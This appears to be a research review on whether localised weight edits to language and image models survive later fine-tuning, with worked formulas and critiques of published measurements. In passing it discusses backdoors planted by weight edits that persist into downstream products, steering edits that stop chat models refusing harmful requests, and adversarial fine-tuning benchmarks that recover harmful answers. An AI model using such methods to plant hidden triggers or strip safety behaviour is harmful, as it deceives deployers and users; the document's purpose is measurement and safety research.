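# Do localised weight edits survive fine-tuning? Evidence from backdoors, safety edits and unlearning

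## What a localised weight edit is, and how fine-tuning can undo it

A localised weight edit changes a small, chosen part of a trained model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers it learned in training. The edit is meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. A large language model has billions of weights, and an edit may change only a single matrix. Downstream fine-tuning is further training of a released or edited model on a user's own data. It is the usual way to adapt a model to a particular task, and it can change every weight, including the edited ones.

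Fine-tuning a language model on unrelated data can undo a successful edit. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with an edit that makes a model name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. Suppose a supplier makes this edit, confirms that it works and ships the model. A customer then fine-tunes the model on support tickets that mention neither company and checks that it handles tickets well before deploying it. Unless someone asks the model about Windows Mobile again, nobody will know whether the edit survived.

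An edit can cause problems whether it fades or persists. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that a supplier whose corrections fade has to repeat them in every fine-tuned copy, while a malicious edit that persists passes unnoticed into every product built on the model. Changing a fact is the simplest kind of edit. Similar weight changes can also strengthen or weaken a behaviour along one direction in the model's activations (embedded steering), or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

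### The parts of a transformer that an edit changes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers: 48 in GPT-2 XL, an older model of 1.5 billion parameters on which much of this research ran, and 32 in the newer LLaMA3-8B. Every layer computes two contributions and adds them to the vector. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also known as a feed-forward module, works on each token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector h after layer l as

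h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and writes its output back into it, so a change in one layer alters the input of every layer above.

An MLP consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix lengthens the incoming vector, typically by a factor of four. The function then sets negative entries to zero or close to it, and the second matrix returns the vector to its original length. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that an MLP works as a memory, in which each row of the first matrix is a key that matches some pattern in the text. Each key is paired with a value in the second matrix, and the layer adds that value to its output in proportion to the match. Researchers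 still analyse MLPs this way, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Meng and colleagues use "key" and "value" a little differently. They treat only the second matrix, W, as the memory. The key k is the whole vector of activations that enters W, the value v is the vector that comes out, and retrieval is the multiplication Wk = v.

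### ROME and MEMIT

The editing method in that paper, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), takes three steps to change W in one layer so that one key produces a new value.

To find the key, Meng and colleagues run the subject ("Windows Mobile 6.5") through the model behind 50 short random prefixes and average the activations that enter W at the subject's last token. To find the value, they search by gradient descent for an output vector that would make the model complete the prompt with the new answer. A second term in this search penalises changes to how the model continues "Windows Mobile 6.5 is a", so that the subject otherwise stays what it was. The search leaves the weights alone. Only the last step changes them:

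W₁ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W is the old matrix, W₁ is the new one, and ᵀ marks a transpose. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a column times a row, so it is a matrix of rank one. The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the old matrix gives for k. The edit adds this difference to the old output for k, so W₁k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v.

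For any other key k′, the output shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′. The factor C⁻¹ reduces the edit's weight along directions that are common in ordinary text, which keeps this shift small for most keys. In tests on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts, the edited model ranked the new answer above the correct one in 100% of cases and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, it ranked the correct answer higher 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

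ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. For a batch of new keys K₁ and values M₁, the change to one matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − WK₁

R collects the gaps for all the facts, and C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the edit preserves old memories. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes W₁k = v as an exact constraint, whereas MEMIT minimises the squared error over all the facts, so each key yields its value only approximately.

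MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers, 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. It first finds the vector that the residual stream should hold after layer 8. The change to layer 3 then makes up a sixth of the difference between the current vector and that target, the change to layer 4 makes up a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes up the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after changing each layer, because each change shifts the keys in the layers above. With 10,000 edits in GPT-J, MEMIT got 96.7% of the new answers right, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied 10,000 times in a row. AlphaEdit, a later related method, confines its changes to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses.

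### Three ways to fine-tune

Full-parameter fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. That is expensive, and *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original matrix W₀ frozen and learns an addition to it:

W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × n matrix, B is d × r and A is r × n, with r far smaller than both d and n. The user trains r(d + n) numbers instead of d × n. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this can cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000.

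DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) splits each matrix into magnitude and direction and trains both. *Dual Decomposition of Weights and Singular Value Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) gives the ingredients: a trainable vector m with one magnitude per column, a low-rank update BA to the direction, and a norm ‖·‖ taken column by column. Together they make

m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

or, in the words of *ChainDoRA* (2026), a learned magnitude times "a normalized, low-rank-updated direction".

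The fine-tuning method affects how an edit is lost and whether it can be recovered. LoRA leaves the edited matrix unchanged and adds BA to it, so fine-tuning can mask the edit, but removing BA restores it. Full-parameter fine-tuning changes the matrix itself, so there is no separate addition to remove. DoRA can disturb an edit even if BA stays at zero, because changing a column's magnitude rescales what that column contributes to the value.

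### When an edit survives

Consider a single edited matrix W₁ with W₁k = v, and let fine-tuning add some update U to it. For the same key the layer now outputs

(W₁ + U)k = v + Uk

The edit is intact at this layer if Uk is zero, and it still works if Uk is too small to change the answer.

What Uk looks like depends on how training builds U. Under plain gradient descent, each training example sends an input x into the matrix and an error signal e back from the output. The error signal is the direction in which the output should move to reduce the loss, scaled by the learning rate. The matrix changes by the outer product exᵀ, and U is the sum of these products over all of training. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, set this out for any linear layer and trace the mathematics to the 1960s. Multiplying by the edited key gives

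Uk = Σ e (x · k)

Each training example shifts the value along its own error signal, in proportion to the overlap x · k between its input x and the edited key k. If all the training inputs are orthogonal to k, the update doesn't change the value. Irie and colleagues make this point for test inputs in general.

A two-dimensional example shows the sizes involved. The edited key is k = (1, 0) and its value is v = (1, 0), where the first number in v counts in favour of "Apple" and the second in favour of "Microsoft". Fine-tuning consists of one input x of length 1, with a total error signal e = (−1, 1), which directly opposes the edit.

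| Overlap x · k | Training input x | Shift Uk | Output v + Uk | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Apple |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.995) | (−0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | Apple |
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) | Microsoft |

The answer flips once the overlap passes 0.5. Longer training can undo the edit even at a small overlap. If the accumulated error signal grows six times as large, an overlap of 0.1 gives the output (0.4, 0.6). The direction of the error signal also matters. A signal of (1, 1) raises both numbers equally, so "Apple" stays ahead at any overlap. Benign fine-tuning is not aimed at reversing the edit, so the table shows something close to the worst case.

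In this derivation, x is the vector of activations that reaches the matrix, not the topic of the training text. Support tickets about printers can therefore produce activations that overlap with a key for Windows Mobile. If the non-linear function outputs only zeros and positive numbers, two keys are orthogonal only when no neuron is active in both, which is unlikely with thousands of neurons.

Besides overwriting the value, fine-tuning can make an edit lose its effect in two other ways. It may change the layers below the edited one, so that the same prompt produces a different key k′. The ROME edit then contributes Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′, and if that scalar is half what it was for k, only half of the correction is applied, even though the edited matrix is unchanged. Fine-tuning may also change the layers above. The editor chose v because the later layers turned it into "Apple" at the time, and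 once those layers change, the same v may lead to another word.

### How far to trust the derivation

The formula for Uk is exact only under plain gradient descent on one matrix, and few people fine-tune language models that way. The usual optimiser, Adam, rescales the step for each weight separately, which breaks the orthogonality. For example, x = (2, 1) and k = (1, −2) have zero overlap. Plain gradient descent changes each row of the matrix by a multiple of (2, 1), which leaves the value at k unchanged. Adam's first step makes the changes within a row equal in size, so the row changes by a multiple of (1, 1) and the value at k changes. Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks the trained weights slightly at every step, also weakens an edit under full-parameter fine-tuning, whatever the data contain.

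LoRA also departs from the formula. Training usually starts from a random A, so at first the relevant overlap is between Ax and Ak, the images of the two vectors in r dimensions, and these can overlap even when x and k are orthogonal. In a model with dozens of layers, the keys, training inputs and error signals also all change during training. The derivation is therefore a candidate explanation that experiments need to test.

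In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,000 facts into LLaMA3-8B by fine-tuning selected weights on one fact at a time. By the end, the success rate had fallen to about 51% on the first 200 facts and was 96% on the last 200. When they instead cycled through all the facts together, every group ended at 97% or higher. In the one-at-a-time training, later facts had overwritten earlier ones in the same weights, as expected if prompts of the same form produce overlapping keys.

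Wen and Zhang varied which layers of GPT-2 XL they fine-tuned. When they edited layer 10 and fine-tuned only five consecutive layers, the fewest edits survived if those five were centred on layer 10, which is consistent with fine-tuning overwriting the edit. In another test they edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers beyond the 10th, 20th, 30th or 40th. Neither the edited matrix nor its key could change in these runs, so changes in the later layers must have caused any loss of edits. More edits survived when fine-tuning started at a higher layer, though this also left fewer weights free to change, so depth was not the only thing that varied. Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all layers. These results suggest that freezing the edited matrix does not reliably preserve an edit.

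One of Wen and Zhang's results does not fit the overlap account well. When the fine-tuning data was in the same format as the edits but about other facts, ROME's edits survived better than those of the competing methods. On ordinary web text, sentiment classification and question answering, ROME and MEMIT did worst. If the same format means similar keys, ROME's edits should have suffered most from the matching data. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties the new fact to the format of the prompt, so training in that format helps preserve it. The overlap formula allows for this, since an error signal can reinforce an edit as well as weaken it, but it does not predict which will happen.

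### Whether knowledge sits in one place

Localised weight editing assumes that a small edit in a well-chosen place is a sensible way to change what a model knows. ROME grew out of a claim about where that place is. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs a prompt three times: once normally, once with noise added to the subject so that the model loses the answer, and once with the noise but a single internal state restored to its normal value. If the answer comes back, that state carried the information. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring states early in the computation was concentrated at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and came mostly from the MLPs. Meng and colleagues concluded that facts about a subject are stored there, and conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could hold any given fact.

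In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where an edit to a given fact will work. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. They also tried erasing and amplifying facts, where the location of the stored fact ought to matter more, but tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

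ROME nevertheless achieved an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In their view, causal tracing still shows where information travels during a computation, but the best place to intervene is a separate question. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and models of at most six billion parameters.

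Yang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) extended the point to newer models. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B at 160 locations, one at a time: each of the 32 layers as a whole, its attention module, its MLP, and either of the MLP's two matrices alone. At nearly every location, the model learned 1,000 new facts almost perfectly, and the results were similar for two other models of about the same size. However, the facts carried over to paraphrases best when the edit was in the early layers, and the model kept more of its general ability when only one MLP matrix changed. In the slides for the conference talk, Yang (2026) presents the result as a challenge to the hypothesis of "localized knowledge storage".

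That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Being able to write a fact into any layer shows that any layer can hold it, but doesn't show where pretraining stored the original. The two studies do undermine the idea that an edit must replace the stored fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up over five or ten others. If so, the old answer may still be in the weights after a successful edit, and fine-tuning might bring back "Microsoft" just by weakening "Apple", without having to teach the model "Microsoft" again.

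## How survival is measured

Suppose the customer's fine-tuned model does not name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile. Fine-tuning may have removed the edit, or the edit may never have worked, and we can't tell which from the final model's answer.

### Four models to compare

A sound experiment compares four models. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, set them out for image generators, and the same scheme fits language models:

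- the original model, M
- the edited-only model, M_ed = edit(M)
- the fine-tuned-only model, M_ft = tune(M)
- the edited-then-fine-tuned model, M_ed-ft = tune(edit(M))

Researchers need to test the original model to know what score means "no effect". Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL passed 22.2% of their tests on zsRE, a common set of editing questions. In one zsRE test by Cheng and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered the success rate of edits to the same model from 63% to 20%. About a third of the edits' effect remains if the unedited model would score zero on this test, but none remains if it would score about 22%, as it did for Meng and colleagues.

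Without testing the edited model before fine-tuning, researchers can't tell edits that never worked from edits that fine-tuning removed. Cheng and colleagues dropped a DeepSeek model from their study because too few edits to it worked. The success rate was 20.17% with 1,000 edits and 0.4% with 10,000, so there was almost nothing for fine-tuning to remove.

The fine-tuned-only model shows what the training does by itself. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five chat models so that they stopped refusing harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on general instructions. In one of the five, SOLAR-10.7B, the edit cut the refusal rate from 60% to 4%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 62%. The same fine-tuning raised the unedited SOLAR's rate from 60% to 79%. The edited model therefore still refused 17 points less often than the unedited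 one, which is 30% of the original 56-point gap. Comparing it only with the original model would suggest that none of the edit survived. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the 30% is a rough estimate.

The fine-tuned-only model also confirms that the training taught the model its new task. A run that learned nothing would preserve every edit.

### Counting the edits that work

For N edits, let sᵢ be 1 if edit i works and 0 if it doesn't. Edit success is the average:

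ES = (1/N) Σ sᵢ

What counts as working depends on the test set. zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions and answers. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 of its records, each with a fact, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. They also built CounterFact, a set of false statements that a model is unlikely to have met in pretraining, such as the one about Apple. Writing Pr(o | p) for the probability of answer o after prompt p, the two rules are:

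- zsRE: sᵢ = 1 if the new answer has the highest probability of all possible answers
- CounterFact: sᵢ = 1 if Pr(new answer | p) > Pr(old answer | p)

Paraphrase success applies the same rule to rewordings of the prompt. Neighbourhood success uses prompts about other facts, where the correct answer should still rank first (zsRE) or at least rank above the edit's new answer (CounterFact). Neighbourhood success can rise as edits fade, because a weaker edit affects other facts less. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, it rose from 72% to 80% as edit success fell from 100% to 58%.

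Edit success is an average over all edits, so gains can cancel losses. The edit flip ratio, which Cheng and colleagues introduced, counts only losses:

EFR = (edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it) / (edits that worked before fine-tuning)

In a hypothetical batch of 100 edits, 80 work before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, 12 of those 80 fail and 10 of the other 20 start to work. Edit success falls only 2 points, from 80% to 78%, but the flip ratio is 12/80, or 15%. Failed edits can start to work because edits in a batch may conflict. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning sometimes erases an edit that was suppressing another.

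This arithmetic also provides a check on published figures. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, all 1,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J worked before fine-tuning, so none could start to work, and 99% worked after it. The flip ratio should therefore be 1%, but they report 6.82%. The flip ratio can also never be smaller than the fall in success, yet in a zsRE test success fell by about 30 points and the reported flip ratio was 15.6%. Their zsRE success rates seem to give partial credit, because one of the rates for 100 edits is 88.79%, and the share of 100 edits that succeed must be a whole percentage. The flip ratios probably use a different criterion from the success rates printed beside them, so it would be unwise to combine the two.

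The counts in He et al. are also inconsistent. Raters judged 43 of 50 images from an edited generator safe before fine-tuning and 40 safe afterwards, and the paper states that 12 of the 43 lost that label. That would leave 31, so nine other images would have to become safe to reach 40, but only seven were not judged safe at the start.

Wen and Zhang use a retention rate, the share of prompts for which the new answer is still the model's first choice once stop words such as "the" are set aside:

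retention rate = (1/N) Σ 1[first non-stop word = new answer]

Editing continued until every edit worked, so in these experiments the retention rate after fine-tuning is 1 minus the flip ratio. The experiments also included 100 unedited facts that the model already knew. If the model loses those facts at the same rate as the edits, fine-tuning is damaging its knowledge in general and the edits are not especially fragile.

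For a backdoor, the corresponding measure is the attack success rate:

ASR = (triggered inputs that produce the target output) / (all triggered inputs)

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's target output. Researchers measure it once after planting the backdoor and again after fine-tuning. A model with no backdoor can also score above zero. If the target output is "positive" and half the test reviews are positive, such a model scores about 50% if it is accurate. The test should therefore contain only inputs whose correct answer differs from the target.

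### How much of an effect is left

Some edits change how often or how strongly a model does something, and a count of successes doesn't suit them. Glass and colleagues use a preservation score, which places the fine-tuned model on a scale between the original and the edited one. If B is the behaviour in question, such as the refusal rate or the average length of an answer, then

P = (B_orig − B_ed-ft) / (B_orig − B_ed)

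A score of 1 means that the whole effect is left, and 0 means that the model is back where it started. Llama-3.2-3B refused 97% of harmful requests originally, 8% after the edit and 63% after supervised fine-tuning, so

P = (0.97 − 0.63) / (0.97 − 0.08) = 0.34 / 0.89 = 0.38

Fine-tuning removed 62% of the edit's effect. The score is above 1 when fine-tuning strengthens the edited behaviour and below 0 when it pushes the model past its starting point. SOLAR's score is −0.04 because the formula compares the model with the original and doesn't account for a model that was fine-tuned but not edited.

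The score is unstable when the edit had little effect before fine-tuning. An edit for brevity shortened Qwen3-14B's answers from 30.8 to 17.1 tokens, and fine-tuning lengthened them again to 26.8. This change of only about ten tokens gives a score of 0.29, which looks like a collapse.

### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests don't reveal where a loss happened. Glass and colleagues therefore also examined the weights. Their edit removes or rescales whatever a matrix W writes into the residual stream along one direction, d. The row vector dᵀW records which inputs make the matrix write along d, and its length ‖dᵀW‖ gives the overall strength. The vector recovery ratio measures how much of that strength has returned:

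ρ = (‖dᵀW_ed-ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_ed‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_ed‖)

The reversal fraction compares the edit, E = W_ed − W_orig, with the fine-tuning update, U = W_ed-ft − W_ed:

rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries. The fraction is 1 if fine-tuning exactly undoes the edit (U = −E) and 0 if the update is orthogonal to the edit.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose dᵀW was (2, 0) before the edit, (0, 0) after it, and (0.1, 0.5) after fine-tuning. Its length is now 0.51, so ρ is about 0.25. The first entry has regained only 0.1 of its original 2, so the reversal fraction is 0.05. The matrix has regained about a quarter of its strength along d, but mostly in response to different inputs than before.

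Both measures can stay near zero while the old behaviour comes back, as happened in several of Glass and colleagues' models. The researchers measured only the matrices that held the edit, but changes in other layers can also stop an edit from working. A model that has lost its usual way of producing refusals may also develop a new one. An intact edit in the weights is therefore weak evidence that the edit still works.

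A third kind of measure uses activations. Cheng and colleagues ran the same prompts through the different models and recorded how far the activations h at each layer had moved from the original:

shift_ed(x) = h_ed(x) − h_orig(x)

and likewise for the two fine-tuned models. The length of this vector is the size of the shift. The cosine between two shifts compares their directions: 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the activations further than editing did, and mostly in other directions, and they take this as a reason why edits disappear.

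A low cosine similarity between the edit's activation shift and the total shift after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the edit was lost. Suppose an edit moves the activations by (1, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 5). The total shift is (1, 5), and its cosine with the edit's shift is only 0.2, even though the edit's contribution is intact. A better test would subtract the activations of the fine-tuned-only model from those of the edited-then-fine-tuned model. In this example, that gives (1, 0), the edit's original shift.

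### Knowledge that should be gone

Most edits produce a new answer or behaviour to test for. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, so the immediate sign of success is a wrong answer or none. But a model can fail to give an answer that its weights still hold, and a little further training may bring that answer back. A test before retraining can't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or just doesn't express it.

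Studies should report survival as a curve, with accuracy on the removed knowledge plotted against the number of training steps and the amount of data. Two unlearned models might look equally successful because both score 25% on a four-choice test, which is what guessing would give. After 100 steps of training on related text, though, one might score 60% and the other 30%.

The curve needs a control, because retraining can also teach a model something it never knew. The ideal control is a model that never had the knowledge and receives the same retraining. If the control also reaches 30%, those 100 steps give no evidence that the second model kept hidden knowledge, though a longer run might still show a difference between them. The test questions should also be about facts that the retraining text leaves out. Otherwise the curve may rise only because the model learned the answers from that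 text.

### Benign and adversarial fine-tuning

Benign fine-tuning tests what can happen to an edit by accident, while adversarial fine-tuning tests what a determined person could do to it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) include both in *TAMPERBENCH*, a common test suite for open-weight models. For each combination of model and fine-tuning method, they try 40 training configurations and report the one that produces the most harmful answers.

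They accept a configuration only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search can find models that agree to harmful requests but are no longer competent to help with them. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

Taking the worst of 40 runs is a reasonable way to measure the risk from an attacker, who can keep trying. Hossain and colleagues do the same for benign fine-tuning, where it overstates the typical risk because ordinary users aren't searching for the most damaging settings. Survival also depends on the strength of the attack, so a defence that holds against 64 steps of training on data that is 2% harmful may fail against a stronger one.

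### Choices that change the verdict

Wen and Zhang tracked the Windows Mobile edit during fine-tuning on web text. The table shows how their results score under the zsRE and CounterFact rules. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | Most probable next words | "Apple" ranks first | "Apple" beats "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After editing | Apple 0.992, Nokia 0.004, Google 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
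| 0.4 epochs | Apple 0.297, Intel 0.179, Nokia 0.004 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 epochs | Intel 0.183, Apple 0.126, IBM 0.056 | No | Yes |
| 1.2 epochs | Intel 0.170, Nokia 0.051, Apple 0.049 | No | Yes |
| 2 epochs | Intel 0.247, Nokia 0.147, Google 0.08 | No | Unknown |

The edit fails the strict zsRE rule from 0.8 epochs onward, but it still passes the lenient CounterFact rule at 1.2 epochs because "Microsoft" has not recovered either. A researcher who stopped at 0.4 epochs would report that the edit survived under both rules.

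There is no neutral rule for when to stop fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang trained each model until it reached a fixed level of performance, such as 95% accuracy at classifying film reviews. The models therefore learned the task about equally well, but some needed more training than others. Glass and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning for 1,024 steps every time, so how much each model learned could vary.

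Benign fine-tuning data also varies in how much it counteracts an edit. Wen and Zhang removed any text that shared a keyword with the edited prompts or their true answers. Glass and colleagues deliberately kept about 0.1% refusals in the data they used to fine-tune models edited not to refuse. Edit success can also differ between two ordinary datasets. In one of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, it was 90% in GPT-J after training on commonsense questions and 76% after training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

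Training is also partly random, and few of these experiments repeat a run with different random seeds. Cheng and colleagues tried two extra seeds for each model with LoRA and DoRA, but compared only scores on the new task, not how well the edits survived. Glass and colleagues repeated one reinforcement learning condition five times, and its refusal rates stayed between 13% and 16%. Reinforcement learning had left the edit's effect almost intact. They did not repeat the supervised runs, in which much of the effect disappeared, and their confidence intervals for those runs reflect only the choice of test prompts.

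## Concepts edited in image generators

Developers edit image generators to stop them drawing nudity or copying a living artist's style, or to make pictures of a profession show men and women equally often. Users then fine-tune the same generators on images unrelated to the edit, often to get a new visual style.

### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually over many steps to produce a picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, used in most of these experiments, the CLIP text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, one per token. The network that removes the noise reads these vectors through its cross-attention layers. In each layer, two matrices turn a text vector c into a key W_k c and a value W_v c. Each region of the unfinished picture produces a query, and the better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value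 the region receives. These are keys and values in the usual attention sense. When someone edits W_k or W_v, the text vector c corresponds to the key in ROME.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes these two matrices. For each of them, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, look for the new matrix W that minimises

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

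E is the set of concepts to edit and P is the set to preserve. The formula generalises MEMIT and has an exact solution, so an edit takes less than a minute. Only the target vᵢ* depends on the purpose of the edit. To erase an artist, the editor uses the old output for a broader word such as "art". To suppress nudity, the editor uses the output for an empty prompt. To debias "doctor", the editor adds the vectors for "male" and "female" to the vector for "doctor" and adjusts the amount of each until the pictures are balanced.

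*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) instead edits the text encoder, applying ROME's rank-one formula to one MLP matrix in CLIP, which changes 0.24% of the model's parameters. It searches for a value that brings the encoder's output for "The Prince of Wales" close to its output for "Prince William" and away from its output for "Prince Charles". The method can edit appearances as well as roles, for example by making the generator draw every computer as a laptop.

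### Debiased professions after training on cartoons

He and colleagues applied both methods and then fine-tuned the edited models. They used 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the Naruto cartoons for full-parameter fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA. They also tried DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a particular object or pet from a few photographs by tying it to a new word. The table gives their results for UCE debiasing in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last four columns show the edited model after each kind of fine-tuning.

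| Profession | Original | Edited only | Full | LoRA | DoRA | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Teacher | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Housekeeper | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Farmer | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Lawyer | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Hairdresser | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
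| Average change from "edited only" | | | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.057 |

It isn't entirely clear what these numbers measure. He and colleagues define them as the deviation from an equal split, so 0 would be perfect balance. But the edited model scores between 0.50 and 0.63 for every profession, so the numbers look more like the share of one gender, with balance at 0.5.

The average change doesn't distinguish an edit that fine-tuning reverses from one that it only disturbs. "CEO" under full-parameter fine-tuning looks like a partial reversal, going from 0.50 to 0.70, about halfway back to the original 0.88. "Teacher" under LoRA shows the largest change in the table, from 0.53 to 0.24, but this moves it further from the original 0.56. Depending on what the numbers mean, the pictures became either more balanced or unbalanced in the other direction. Either way, the old bias did not return.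 Of the 24 results, 13 moved towards the original value and 11 moved away from it, about the split expected by chance.

Chance may also explain much of the size of the changes. He and colleagues report generating 30 images per profession from each model. If the numbers are shares, two batches of 30 from the same perfectly balanced model would differ by about 0.10 on average. Some entries, such as 0.49, are impossible with 30 images or fewer, so the real batches may have been larger. The DreamBooth results also suggest that chance played a part. According to the paper, DreamBooth trained only the new word. If so, a prompt about a CEO used the same weights before and after fine-tuning, and the average change of 0.057 can't be due to fine-tuning.

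The paper also describes LoRA and DoRA inconsistently, as training only the text encoder in one passage and as freezing it in another. If they trained only the text encoder, the matrices UCE edited never changed, and any loss of the edit's effect must have come from a change in the text vectors that reach them.

Role and appearance edits made with ReFACT mostly survived. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 82–84% of them worked after LoRA and 75–82% after DoRA, depending on the rank of the update. Arad and colleagues measured 93% for fresh edits on a slightly larger version of the same test set, and 1% for the unedited model. These figures don't fit well with He and colleagues' general conclusion that edits fail to persist. In the larger model SDXL, only 17–49% of the edits worked after fine-tuning, but they had been weak before it too. He and colleagues recommend UCE as the more robust method. But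 they used UCE for debiasing and unsafe content and ReFACT for roles and appearances, so they never compared the two on the same task.

### Unsafe images

To test the removal of unsafe content, He and colleagues took 50 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing images. People judged one image per prompt from each model. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter replaced some images with a black square, so people could not judge those images.

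| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited only | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Full, not edited | 29 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Full, edited first | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| LoRA, not edited | 26 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| LoRA, edited first | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| DoRA, not edited | 34 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| DoRA, edited first | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Whether the edit survived fine-tuning depends on whether one counts unsafe or safe images. Before fine-tuning, the edited model produced eight fewer unsafe images than the unedited one. After full-parameter fine-tuning, both produced eight, and they differed by only three under LoRA and one under DoRA, so by this count the edit seems nearly gone. But the edited model also produced eight more safe images before fine-tuning, and it still produced ten more after full-parameter fine-tuning, five more after LoRA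 and eight more after DoRA.

The blocked images account for the discrepancy. He and colleagues interpret the fall from seven blocked images to none as a further loss of safety, because the filter no longer triggers where it should. The fall may equally mean that the edited model produced fewer images that needed blocking. If every blocked image was unsafe, the edited models produced far fewer unsafe images after full-parameter fine-tuning (8 against 18) and DoRA (5 against 16), and slightly fewer after LoRA (15 against 18).

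Of the 36 images labelled safe after editing, six lost that label under full-parameter fine-tuning, seven under LoRA and one under DoRA. These flip counts don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that DoRA is the most destructive method.

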